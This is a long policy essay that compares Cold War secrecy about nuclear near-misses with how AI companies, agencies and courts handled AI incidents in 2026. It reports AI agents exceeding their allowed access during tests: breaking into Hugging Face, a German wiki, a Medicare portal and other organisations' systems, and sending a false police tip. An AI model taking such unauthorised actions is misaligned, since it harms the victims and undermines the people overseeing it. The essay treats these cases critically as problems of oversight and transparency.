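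By then the State Department had taken the volume off its website, citing technical reasons. It reappeared in 2025 without 15 pages, including the Perroots memorandum and the CIA's response to it. A State Department official told the Washington Post that the courts had upheld withholding the information and that the department "was not required to provide public notice". But the courts had decided only what the CIA must hand over. The National Security Archive (2025) points out that the appeals court had not discussed removing anything already in print. The Post called the removal the first known case of the department deleting declassified documents from the series.

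Nate Jones, who wrote the Post report, had spent more than a decade at the Archive pressing for these records. In *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, Reader Supported News' reprint of his article, he recalls the department telling him that he was the reason for the deletion. If a lawsuit can lead to the removal of a document that is already public, requesters have a new reason to hesitate before suing. The deletion didn't make the pages secret again, though, because the Archive had kept copies and put them online the same day the Post's story appeared.

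Getting a full document can be slow even after an official history has quoted it. The official history quotes a British paper on Able Archer, but when the Archive asked the Reagan presidential library for the paper, the archivist replied that it would have to go through mandatory review, behind about 6,000 other requests. Federal agencies ended the 2024 fiscal year with more than 250,000 overdue FOIA requests.

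When agencies do answer requests, their answers can be strange. The Air Force once claimed that parts of a thirty-year-old report were still secret for all nine reasons the classification rules then allowed. The National Security Agency (NSA) answered a request about Able Archer with a "declassified" Wikipedia article.

### Nobody to write to

This system is slow, but it lets a persistent person with no official position force a government to consider releasing a document. Schlosser could request the Pentagon's internal record of accidents without knowing which ones it contained.

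The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) gives the public no right to demand records from a company. It applies to records that a federal agency has created or obtained, and the courts read that narrowly. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), doctors wanted the raw data from a study of diabetes drugs that private researchers had run on federal grants. The Supreme Court ruled that the data were not agency records because the government had never obtained a copy, although it had the right to. The argument for applying FOIA is even weaker for an AI company that pays for its own tests.

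If a US agency classified a report on an AI incident in 2026, the report would ordinarily be declassified at the end of 2051. A company never has to release its own report, and by 2051 the company may have been sold, gone bankrupt or lost the files.

The company may also have deleted the records. Federal agencies need the National Archives' approval before they destroy records. Companies must keep certain kinds, such as tax and accounting papers, but mostly decide for themselves whether to keep the rest. California's SB 53 requires a developer that blacks out part of a published safety document to keep the full text for five years, but it has no similar rule for logs of what an agent did. A company that foresees a lawsuit must preserve the evidence, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. These rules help once somebody knows that something went wrong. In August,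 Anthropic could find a break-in from January because it still had the transcripts. If it had routinely deleted them after 30 days, it would have broken no general law and would not have found the break-in.

Companies have a good reason to delete some records, since conversations with customers contain private information and European law discourages keeping it longer than necessary. That reason is much weaker for logs of tests and internal agents, which mostly record machine activity.

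### Borrowing someone else's powers

Outsiders who want company records have to rely on people who can demand them.

State attorneys general can issue subpoenas before they bring a case. The 15 who wrote to OpenAI in August 2026 began by telling it to preserve its records, which it could otherwise delete. California's lawsuit, filed in November, should let the state's lawyers demand internal documents and question employees under oath. States normally exempt investigative files from public records laws, so most of what the lawyers collect will stay private, but the public will see what they quote in court.

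Congressional committees can demand documents and publish them, and they don't have to accept a company's claim that something is a trade secret. But the majority party controls the subpoenas, so members in the minority can do little more than write letters. FOIA does not cover Congress, so whatever a committee chooses not to publish stays closed. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September 2026.

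Parliaments have similar powers but more trouble using them against foreign companies. A British House of Commons committee succeeded in 2018, after Mark Zuckerberg had repeatedly declined to testify about Facebook. The committee learned that Ted Kramer, an American businessman suing Facebook in California, was visiting London with a set of the company's internal emails. An official of the House went to his hotel and ordered him to hand them over. A Californian court had sealed the emails, but it could not stop the committee from publishing about 250 pages of them. A committee investigating an AI company could try the same thing if someone holding the company's records were in the country.

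The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents and written answers from companies. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a 20-page list of questions, some of them about a bug that had exposed users' chat titles and payment details. The list became public only because the Washington Post obtained a copy, and the FTC has not published the answers. Federal law forbids the FTC to release most of what it obtains by compulsion and exempts that material from the Freedom of Information Act. In late September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating AI companies across the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The public may learn little unless the investigation leads to a lawsuit, settlement or published study.

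Outsiders can obtain more of a company's files through private lawsuits, because in American courts each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order that OpenAI give the New York Times and other publishers 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations for their copyright case, though a protective order limits who may read them. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI made more public. That month the court unsealed documents from the case, including private notes by the company's president, Greg Brockman. They deal mostly with who would control OpenAI and profit from it.

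Discovery is a poor way to learn about near-misses because it needs a plaintiff. To sue in federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete injury, and in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court ruled that people could not claim damages for a risk that had never materialised. A near-miss usually leaves nobody who qualifies. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI over a real intrusion, but if an engineer stopped an agent at the last moment, nobody would have been injured. State attorneys general can sometimes sue without an injured party, which is partly why the California case is important.

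All these routes also depend on outsiders already knowing about an incident. The attorneys general wrote to OpenAI because the Hugging Face breach had been in the news for weeks. They would not have known to ask about the false tip in the Philadelphia police's spam folder.

### When a government holds the company's report

Once a company sends a report to a federal agency, a journalist can request it under FOIA. The main obstacle is Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets, as well as commercial information that a company has given the government in confidence.

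Until 2019, most courts protected information that a company had been required to submit only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. That year, the Supreme Court considered a South Dakota newspaper's request for the amount each store received from food stamps. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, it ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The retailers did not have to prove that publication would harm them. An AI company that has kept an incident quiet can easily show that it normally keeps such information private, which helps the government justify withholding it.

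A requester would still have some arguments. The Court left open whether a company can claim the exemption without a government promise of confidentiality. Since 2016 agencies have also had to identify a foreseeable harm from disclosure, though courts disagree about what this requires for business information. And the information must be commercial. In 2025 a federal appeals court in California held that companies' reports on the race and sex of their workers were not commercial. The date an agent entered a hospital's network doesn't look very commercial either. If the agency agreed to release the records, the company could still sue to stop it.

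Congress could avoid most of these disputes by telling companies in advance that the government will publish the basic facts. Nuclear power companies already report on those terms. An AI company would then find it much harder to claim that it had been promised secrecy for the date, the type of system affected and the people notified.

California's SB 53, by contrast, exempts incident reports, and summaries of companies' assessments of internal risk, from the state's public records act. The exemption covers every report, so nobody has to weigh the public interest in releasing a particular one. Lawmakers wanted companies to report candidly and had reason to worry about exposing security flaws. Confidentiality is fair for voluntary reports, since companies could otherwise send nothing, but it is harder to justify for reports the law requires.

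From January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed and the details combined. The summary may contain very little, because there are so few frontier developers that details could identify them. Even a count would be useful. If it is zero for 2026, when companies have admitted to dozens of incidents, Californians will know that none of them met the law's definition or that companies did not comply.

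#### A second layer of secrecy

A further difficulty is that intelligence and defence officials are running the federal reporting system now taking shape. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, according to Stan. These officials work with classified information every day, and they could think an enemy should not see a report that describes how an AI agent got past a company's defences.

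Officials could not simply classify a company's own logs. The executive order on classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a company with no secrecy agreement could still publish its account. But officials could classify what they write about the incident, such as an assessment of what the same model could do to a power grid, because the order allows them to classify information about infrastructure vulnerabilities. They might also treat the details in their copy of the company's report as secret if the company had sent it over a classified network. Companies that sell to the Pentagon would probably take a request for silence seriously.

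The government has stronger powers over private information in a few fields, but no similar power covers AI incidents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, for example, the patent office can order inventors to keep their inventions secret when a defence agency objects to publication, and several thousand of these orders are in force.

If officials did classify such a record, an outsider would have to get through both kinds of secrecy. The classification might end in 2051, but the agency could then withhold the same pages as confidential business information, which has no expiry date. A government file still has an advantage over a company's, because the law requires the agency to keep it until officials decide whether it is worth preserving, and a historian can at least request it.

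Congress or the White House could reduce the risk by having reports go first to a civilian body, such as NIST, in unclassified form, with a separate classified annex for the few details that need it. The military already has to separate classified from unclassified information when it warns a local sheriff that a crashed bomber is dangerous without revealing secret details about the bomb.

### The Chinese ship

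In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military had a near-miss involving AI. An intelligence report circulated saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship but called the operation off when officials looked more closely at the intelligence. CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

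An analyst at Special Operations Command entered details of the ship's cargo into a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The second step may have done as much damage as the first, because officers are used to trusting documents in that format and could not have told from the report's appearance where the conclusion came from.

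By the time someone checked, aircraft were in the air. One of four anonymous sources told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That is an opinion, and Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* (2026) correctly says that the public evidence can't establish whether a boarding would have led to fighting. In a 1993 precedent that did not involve AI, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran, and the US Navy followed it for weeks. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. China was furious and demanded an apology, which it did not get, but nobody fired a shot. Armed Americans boarding a ship during another war would have been more dangerous than an agreed inspection in port.

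The Yinhe affair was public as it happened, but in the 2026 case the government has not published the ship's name, the date or the type of chatbot. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and CNN could not find out what the cargo really was. The story took four to six months to come out, and as far as anyone knows it came out only because people talked. As in the older nuclear cases, officials discovered the mistake quickly and then kept quiet about it.

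The episode also falls outside every reporting category described so far. No nuclear weapon was involved, so the Pentagon's accident terms don't apply. Nobody died, so it is not a critical safety incident under state law. The chatbot followed the analyst's instructions but got the answer wrong, so it was not a control incident, and the October practices would not have called for a report.

An agency would probably refuse a FOIA request for the false report under Exemptions 1 and 3, or decline to confirm or deny that the report exists. The report would ordinarily be declassified at the end of 2051, but an exemption for the intercepts could delay that to 2076. If the chatbot was a commercial product, its maker may also have a record of the conversation, which outsiders have no right to see.

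Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked that the agencies' inspectors general get unrestricted access to the records, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter also covers a February strike on an Iranian school in Minab that killed nearly 200 people, in which the military reportedly relied on outdated information. It includes any other cases that remain secret, according to Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), and calls for more openness about the findings. One person told CNN that AI tools had produced similar falsehoods elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

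The senators addressed their letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and to Clayton. Three weeks later, Clayton joined in warning AI companies that the government would not tolerate "delayed notification".

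## Does the profit motive make companies more secretive than states?

Military services hid nuclear accidents for decades, so an organisation does not need a profit motive to hide bad news. An AI company has reasons for silence that an air force lacks, such as customers who can leave and rivals who can learn from its mistakes. But it also has commercial reasons to disclose incidents, and in 2026 these sometimes outweighed the reasons for silence.

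### What a company can lose

Anthropic is the easiest company to examine because it had to publish a prospectus, which describes a company's business and risks to investors, before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Losing either customer over an incident would immediately reduce its revenue.

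Anthropic's founders and staff also have money at stake. At the offer price, the seven co-founders' shares were worth nearly $150 billion (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days before selling, and employees could sell no more than 10% of their holdings on the first day (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). During that period, an employee who knows of an undisclosed incident holds shares that would probably fall if it became public. In the longer run, the listing may make staff freer to talk, because they can sell their shares and because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud.

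An admission can also become evidence in a lawsuit, and insurance may not cover the damages. In its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A detailed account of an incident might also reveal to competitors how a company trains and tests its models.

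The legal penalty for silence is small compared with a large AI company's revenue. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

But companies may overestimate how much disclosing incidents will cost them. Between July and October, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its models, the false police tip and the visa applications. In November investors paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 range the company had first set, and the first trade was at $111.50. It's hard to see a penalty in those prices, though nobody can know what the shares would have fetched without the incidents, and none of the incidents did much damage.

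Companies can also benefit from disclosing incidents first. A company that publishes its own account chooses the emphasis, whereas Google had to answer a reporter's questions about Gemini's break-ins. Officials may listen more to a company that brings them problems. Anthropic told investors that the market would reward trustworthy AI, but conceded in the same prospectus that the returns on its safety spending are unclear (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*).

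### What a military service can lose

Armed forces need allies to host their bases and voters to tolerate their weapons. After the 1966 accident at Palomares, Spain banned American flights carrying nuclear weapons from its airspace. The issue was even more delicate in Japan, where the government had promised not to allow nuclear weapons into the country. In December 1965 a Navy plane carrying a hydrogen bomb rolled off the aircraft carrier Ticonderoga into the Pacific and sank with its pilot. The Pentagon's 1981 list placed the accident more than 500 miles from land. In 1989 the researchers William Arkin and Joshua Handler used the ship's records to show that it had happened about 80 miles from a Japanese island chain, and that the carrier had then sailed to a port in Japan.

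Government officials also worry about lawsuits. In April 1947 an Atomic Energy Commission official told staff to keep secret any papers on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". A year later a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers sued. The Air Force refused to show its accident report even to the judge, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). One engineer's daughter found the declassified report in 2000. It described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the secret equipment. A court later refused to reopen the case because the Air Force could have feared revealing how the aircraft itself worked. That is possible, but a company could not have claimed a state secret.

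Bad news can also help a military service get funding. In 2014, after scandals in the nuclear forces, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel promised to increase spending on them by about 10% a year for five years. A general who admits that his equipment is old and his crews are exhausted has a case for more money, but his case is weaker if he admits that his officers broke the rules.

### The missile crews at Malmstrom

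In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan searched American military records for nuclear near-misses, many of them from the Cuban missile crisis, to test two theories about dangerous technology. Scholars of "high reliability" organisations thought that leaders who put safety first, install backups and learn from mistakes could run such technology almost without serious accidents. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that serious accidents were bound to happen eventually in complicated systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Nuclear weapons should have been a favourable case for the high-reliability theory, since the military had money, discipline and every reason to be careful. Sagan found that the record fitted Perrow's theory better.

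During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were hurrying to get the first Minuteman missiles ready. They rigged the system so that they could launch missiles on their own, which was a serious breach of the safety rules. When investigators arrived after the crisis, people at the base altered the evidence to hide this from higher authorities.

Sagan used cases like this to explain why organisations learn less from near-misses than the optimists expected. The causes are often ambiguous, and leaders prefer to blame operators rather than their own policies. Operators who expect blame leave things out of their reports, and secrecy keeps the rest of the organisation from finding out. None of this depends on profit, since the risk to the Malmstrom officers was losing their careers.

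Half a century later, dozens of missile officers at the same base cheated on their proficiency tests or knew about the cheating. The Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, blamed a climate of fear in which officers believed they needed perfect scores to be promoted.

Todd La Porte, a leading high-reliability scholar, complained in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that Sagan had exaggerated his side's optimism. Sagan's evidence also can't show how often crews hid their mistakes, because he could find only cover-ups that left a trace. But one well-documented cover-up proves that people will falsify a nuclear safety record without a financial motive. An engineer at an AI company who wrongly connected a test to the internet has much the same motive to hide the mistake, so safe harbours for candid reports would matter there too.

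### OpenAI changes sides on SB 53

OpenAI's position on California's reporting law moved a long way in a year. The company had opposed Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, and did not support it until Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates the opposition to 2024, but that was the earlier bill.)

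On 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger security throughout development, to stop models from evading a company's internal controls.

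OpenAI's proposed definition fits the Hugging Face breach well but other incidents poorly. The agents that took over the German wiki and the model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police probably didn't compromise anyone's confidential information. If Reuters' account is right, OpenAI's leaders probably knew about the wiki takeover when the company published a definition that left it out. OpenAI also asked for a duty to monitor, whereas on 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for a duty to disclose.

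OpenAI risked little by making the request, because California's legislative session had only days left. It may also prefer similar state rules to many different ones, and hopes they will become a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". But the breach could also have changed minds inside the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny", yet welcomed the request, because policymakers still find it surprising that a model can be dangerous before its release. His response seems fair, since the proposal would have improved the law even though OpenAI changed its position after an embarrassment.

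### What Anthropic told its investors

A company preparing to sell shares in the United States can submit a draft prospectus privately to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but it must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. Anthropic announced its private submission on 1 June 2026. It published the prospectus on 26 October and set its price range on 10 November, 15 days later. Reuters had already obtained the draft in September.

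In the published filing, Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model obtained administrator access, changed settings and saw an individual's personal data. The company said it had notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had coordinated or tried to evade human oversight. It did not name the organisations. Anthropic had published all four incidents before the filing, although NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* calls them "previously undisclosed".

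Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* reports that Anthropic disclosed a training delay on page 52 of its prospectus. The company said it had postponed the initial training of a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft of the model and its intellectual property. It warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. It also said that it might not notice a major acceleration in its AI development until afterwards, because the indicators it tracks can lag. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes another warning, that some capabilities may emerge only after a model's release and force the company to withdraw it.

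The law explains much of this candour. Investors can sue over an important omission from a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A general warning of a danger may not be enough, as Google's parent, Alphabet, had already learned. In March 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that could have exposed the private details of up to 500,000 accounts. Google did not disclose it until The Wall Street Journal reported it that October, and in the meantime Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the shareholders' suit proceed, holding that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

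#### The four-day rule

Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic must also follow an SEC rule on cybersecurity incidents. A listed company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its likely effect on the business (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, 2026).

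The disclosure period begins when the company decides that an incident is material rather than when it discovers the incident, although it may not delay the decision unreasonably. If a company discovered the theft of a model on Monday 11 January 2027 and decided on Friday 22 January that it was material, the company would have until Thursday 28 January to disclose it, 17 days after the discovery. The US attorney general can allow a longer delay if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

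The rule would miss most of the AI incidents of 2026. It covers unauthorised events that endanger the listed company's own systems or the information in them. If a company's agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital's systems are in danger, so the rule may not apply to the AI company. An incident must also be important to investors, which is a high bar for a very large company. A hypothetical break-in costing Anthropic $50 million would amount to about 0.3% of one quarter's revenue. Damage to the company's reputation could make even a low-cost incident important to investors, but the company itself judges whether it does. Merken and Scarcella note that if a test reveals alarming behaviour but harms nobody, the company may have no clear duty to tell the public.

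Google and Meta were publicly traded long before Anthropic, so Khaleej Times is right to call Anthropic the first publicly traded frontier AI company only if the term is limited to companies that do little besides AI. Google's record suggests that being publicly traded doesn't by itself make a company forthcoming. Google took seven weeks to admit Gemini's break-ins. OpenAI, which is still private, admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering it, though the breach was already public by then.

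### Is danger a selling point?

Some critics think AI companies disclose incidents because seeming dangerous is good marketing. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider, quoted by The Next Web, argued that OpenAI can describe its unreleased models as frighteningly good at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. The newsletter AI Central examined a run of incidents from the autumn, concluded that each one "deflated" on inspection, and argued that the companies benefit from being the loudest voices warning about AI.

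The claim that the profit motive makes companies more secretive than states has some merit. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has warned of persistent attacks by AI systems built on open models, many of them Chinese, and said that people will need "really superior models to fend them off". OpenAI sells such models. But military services made similar arguments during the Cold War, and were much more willing to publicise Soviet bombers and missiles than faults in their own.

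But marketing cannot explain the incidents that companies kept quiet about. OpenAI did not advertise the German wiki. AI Central's own list includes a disclosure by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that OpenAI agents had made unauthorised edits on its sites and sent millions of requests that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. If OpenAI had wanted to boast about its agents, it would probably have announced this itself.

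Anthropic's prospectus is a useful test because it is the document in which the company had most to gain from impressing investors. It devoted 93 pages to risks, against 38 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Lawyers probably had more influence on that length than salespeople did. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, however, the blogger thezvi argues that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound as much like a normal business as possible. If Anthropic thought that talk of catastrophe raised its share price, it would have had little reason to tone it down.

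#### Rules that burden competitors

A related criticism is that large companies ask for regulation because smaller rivals can't afford it. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Fortune that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" around established companies, because newcomers would have to pay for more staff and monitoring. He said this even though stricter rules might bring his firm customers. OpenAI had made the same point in 2025 when it opposed state rules, writing to Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot".

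The objection is weaker for SB 53 than for regulation in general. The law covers only developers of very large models, and its heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue, so it poses little threat to a start-up with a dozen engineers. The rules could still hurt a mid-sized competitor trying to catch up with OpenAI. Kimura himself thinks the proposals could both protect OpenAI and be necessary.

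The companies' best reply is that they have slowed their own work for the sake of safety. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In late September it held back a new model after poor results in safety tests. Anthropic delayed its new model, suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments.

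These costs are real, but outsiders know their size only from what the companies say. AI Central reports that OpenAI moved 5 to 10% of its computing power to safety monitoring while keeping all its commercial products running, and that its executive Mark Chen said the company would not "shoot ourselves in the foot". Anthropic's delay also protected its trade secrets, so it would have made commercial sense even for a company indifferent to public safety. Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Dario Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace.

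### Rivals can loosen tongues or tie them

A company that cared only about money would disclose an incident when

*p* × *E* > *D*

where *p* is the chance that the incident will come out anyway, *E* is the cost if someone else exposes it, and *D* is the cost of disclosing it voluntarily. If exposure by a newspaper would cost three times as much as an admission, the company should speak whenever the chance of exposure is above one in three. The formula ignores conscience and law, but it helps to explain why profit can push either way. During the Cold War the threat of prison kept *p* low for nuclear accidents at remote bases. An AI company whose agent has entered someone else's network faces a much higher *p*, because victims, contractors and researchers may all notice.

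Competition raises *p* further, since rivals share contractors and hire each other's staff. It also raises *D* for the first company to disclose. California has sued only OpenAI, although other companies have admitted break-ins too. The Hugging Face breach was the most serious incident, so the state may have sued OpenAI because of the damage rather than the disclosure. A cautious lawyer at another company could still conclude that it is safer to let a rival disclose first.

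The companies also have a shared reason for silence. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any AI company could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them. If they acted like a cartel, each would keep its own secrets and hope the others did too. Such silence would be hard to sustain because each company also wants to look safer than its rivals, and it did not last after OpenAI's admission in July.

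The formula fits OpenAI's 2023 breach, which left no outside victim to complain and stayed out of the press for over a year. It fits Anthropic poorly, since the company disclosed break-ins that the victims do not seem to have noticed and a tip that was in a police spam folder. Anthropic may have valued its reputation for safety enough to accept the embarrassment. It had also given the SEC a draft prospectus in June, and hiding known incidents from future shareholders would have been legally risky. The US military has to ask Congress for money every year, but it can put its most awkward answers in a classified annex.

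## What does delay cost when the technology moves fast?

Nuclear alarms were over in minutes, but the missiles and satellites involved stayed in service for decades. The AI incidents that companies have disclosed so far lasted from hours to weeks, and the companies have often replaced the models involved within months. A warning about an AI incident can therefore protect the next target if it comes quickly, but a late one may describe a model that few people still use.

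### Time to warn the next target

An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and officers who see one on a screen have only part of that time to decide whether it is real. Nobody outside could have helped Petrov in that time, so publicity could only help later, when engineers and politicians might learn from the mistake.

AI incidents have left more time to warn others. OpenAI's agents were using unauthorised message boards by May 2026 and attacked Hugging Face in July. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Mission Local that OpenAI seemed to have had red flags and "continued business as usual". If the company had told others in June that its agents were leaving messages on strangers' websites, Hugging Face would have had some weeks to look for them. That assumes OpenAI's staff understood what they were seeing, which no independent party has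 investigated.

The Medicare break-in was quick, but the flaw that allowed it stayed open for 88 days, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails that the Australian government gave to parliament in November. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and Services Australia, which runs the portal, confirmed the flaw on 15 September.

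### Old equipment and new models

A nuclear secret could come out years late and still matter, because the systems involved were often still in use. In 1993, when Scott Sagan published his account of the rule-breaking at Malmstrom, the silos there still held Minuteman missiles, as they do today. Petrov's story emerged while Russia still relied on the same family of early-warning satellites. The older weapons that worried Bob Peurifoy in 1974 were still on alert in 1990, so press reports that spring could help get one type off the bombers. Goldsboro is different, because the Air Force had retired that type of bomb more than forty years before the public heard the full story.

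Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside organisation in January. By then, the company had already released Claude Opus 5. A researcher investigating why the January model behaved as it did would have had to study a superseded model, and would have needed Anthropic's permission to study the early version at all. METR and Redwood Research had this access problem within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, when they could not query the main model.

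A late report can still be useful if it explains how a company tests and monitors its models, because those practices may change more slowly than the models do. Irregular, the outside testing firm, made a mistake in setting up its tests that affected models from more than one company, and a report about it would have been useful whichever model came next. Older models can also still be in use, as Claude Haiku 4.5 was when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police at about nine months old. But a late report is less informative about what the newest model would do.

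### The 84 days

Australia's wait can be put in terms of AI progress. One common measure is the longest task that a model can reliably finish by itself, counted in the time a human expert would need. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two sets of such results. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of software tasks in METR's tests had doubled about every four months since late 2024. If the doubling time is *d* days, then over *t* days task length grows by a factor of

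2^(*t*/*d*)

If the length of task a model can handle doubles every four months, or about 122 days, it grows by a factor of 2^(84/122), or about 1.6, in 84 days. A model that could handle a one-hour task at the start of that period would be followed by one that could handle a task of about 96 minutes at the end.

The result depends on the doubling time. AISI estimated 4.7 months for its own cybersecurity tasks, which are closer to what the agent did in Australia, and that gives a factor of 1.5. Its November 2025 estimate of eight months gives 1.3. But the newest models in the May comparison were well ahead of both cyber trends, so 1.5 may be too low. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and its limit on how much text a model could process led it to understate what the best models could do. AISI does not present the curve as a forecast. The factor of 1.6 is a rough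 average for one kind of skill, and it doesn't mean that models became 1.6 times as dangerous.

Progress also comes in jumps, with new releases. During those 84 days Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, xAI released Grok 4.6, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, a week before its email reached Australia. Counting releases can understate the change. AISI found, for example, that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview did noticeably better than the version it had tested before.

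The interval was about 83 days, not 84, because the two dates come from different time zones. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, which was the date in America. The email arrived on 10 September in Australia, when it was still 9 September in America. The one-day difference does not affect the factor.

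It is more useful to split the delay by who was responsible for it:

| What was happening | Dates | Days | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not recorded the break-in | 19 June to 12 August | 54 | 1.36 times |
| OpenAI had recorded it but not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 | 1.18 times |
| The email had arrived but the prime minister's office had not heard | 10 to 19 September | 9 | 1.05 times |

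A legal deadline for reporting could have removed most of the 29 days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days, and the Australian government was responsible for the last nine. OpenAI may have noticed the break-in before 12 August, since the documents show only that its security team had recorded it by then.

Legislatures are much slower than any of this. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years. Two years is six doublings at the four-month rate. If California enacts Newsom's new plan in 2027 and it takes effect in January 2028, more than four doublings could pass between the Hugging Face breach and the rule that would have covered it. Reporting an incident 29 days sooner helps the owner of a broken website but makes little difference to a legislature that needs eighteen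 months.

### When a near-miss becomes a focusing event

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, visible event that opens a chance for policy change. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) adds that such an event is uncommon, that it does harm or suggests greater harm to come, and that officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. A near-miss can suggest greater harm to come, but a classified one doesn't meet Birkland's definition because officials learn of it before the public does.

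The Cuban missile crisis prompted Washington and Moscow to agree on a hotline within eight months. The Americans who negotiated it didn't know that the Soviet submarine B-59 had carried a nuclear torpedo during the crisis. When Americans found out in 2002, the story changed how historians saw the crisis, but it was far too late to influence the agreements of the 1960s. The 1961 Goldsboro accident drew wide press coverage in 2013, but no law followed.

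Prompt publicity does not guarantee a result either. Yeltsin announced the Norwegian rocket alarm a day after it happened. In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to share early-warning data, and in 2000 they signed an agreement to run a joint centre in Moscow, but the centre never opened.

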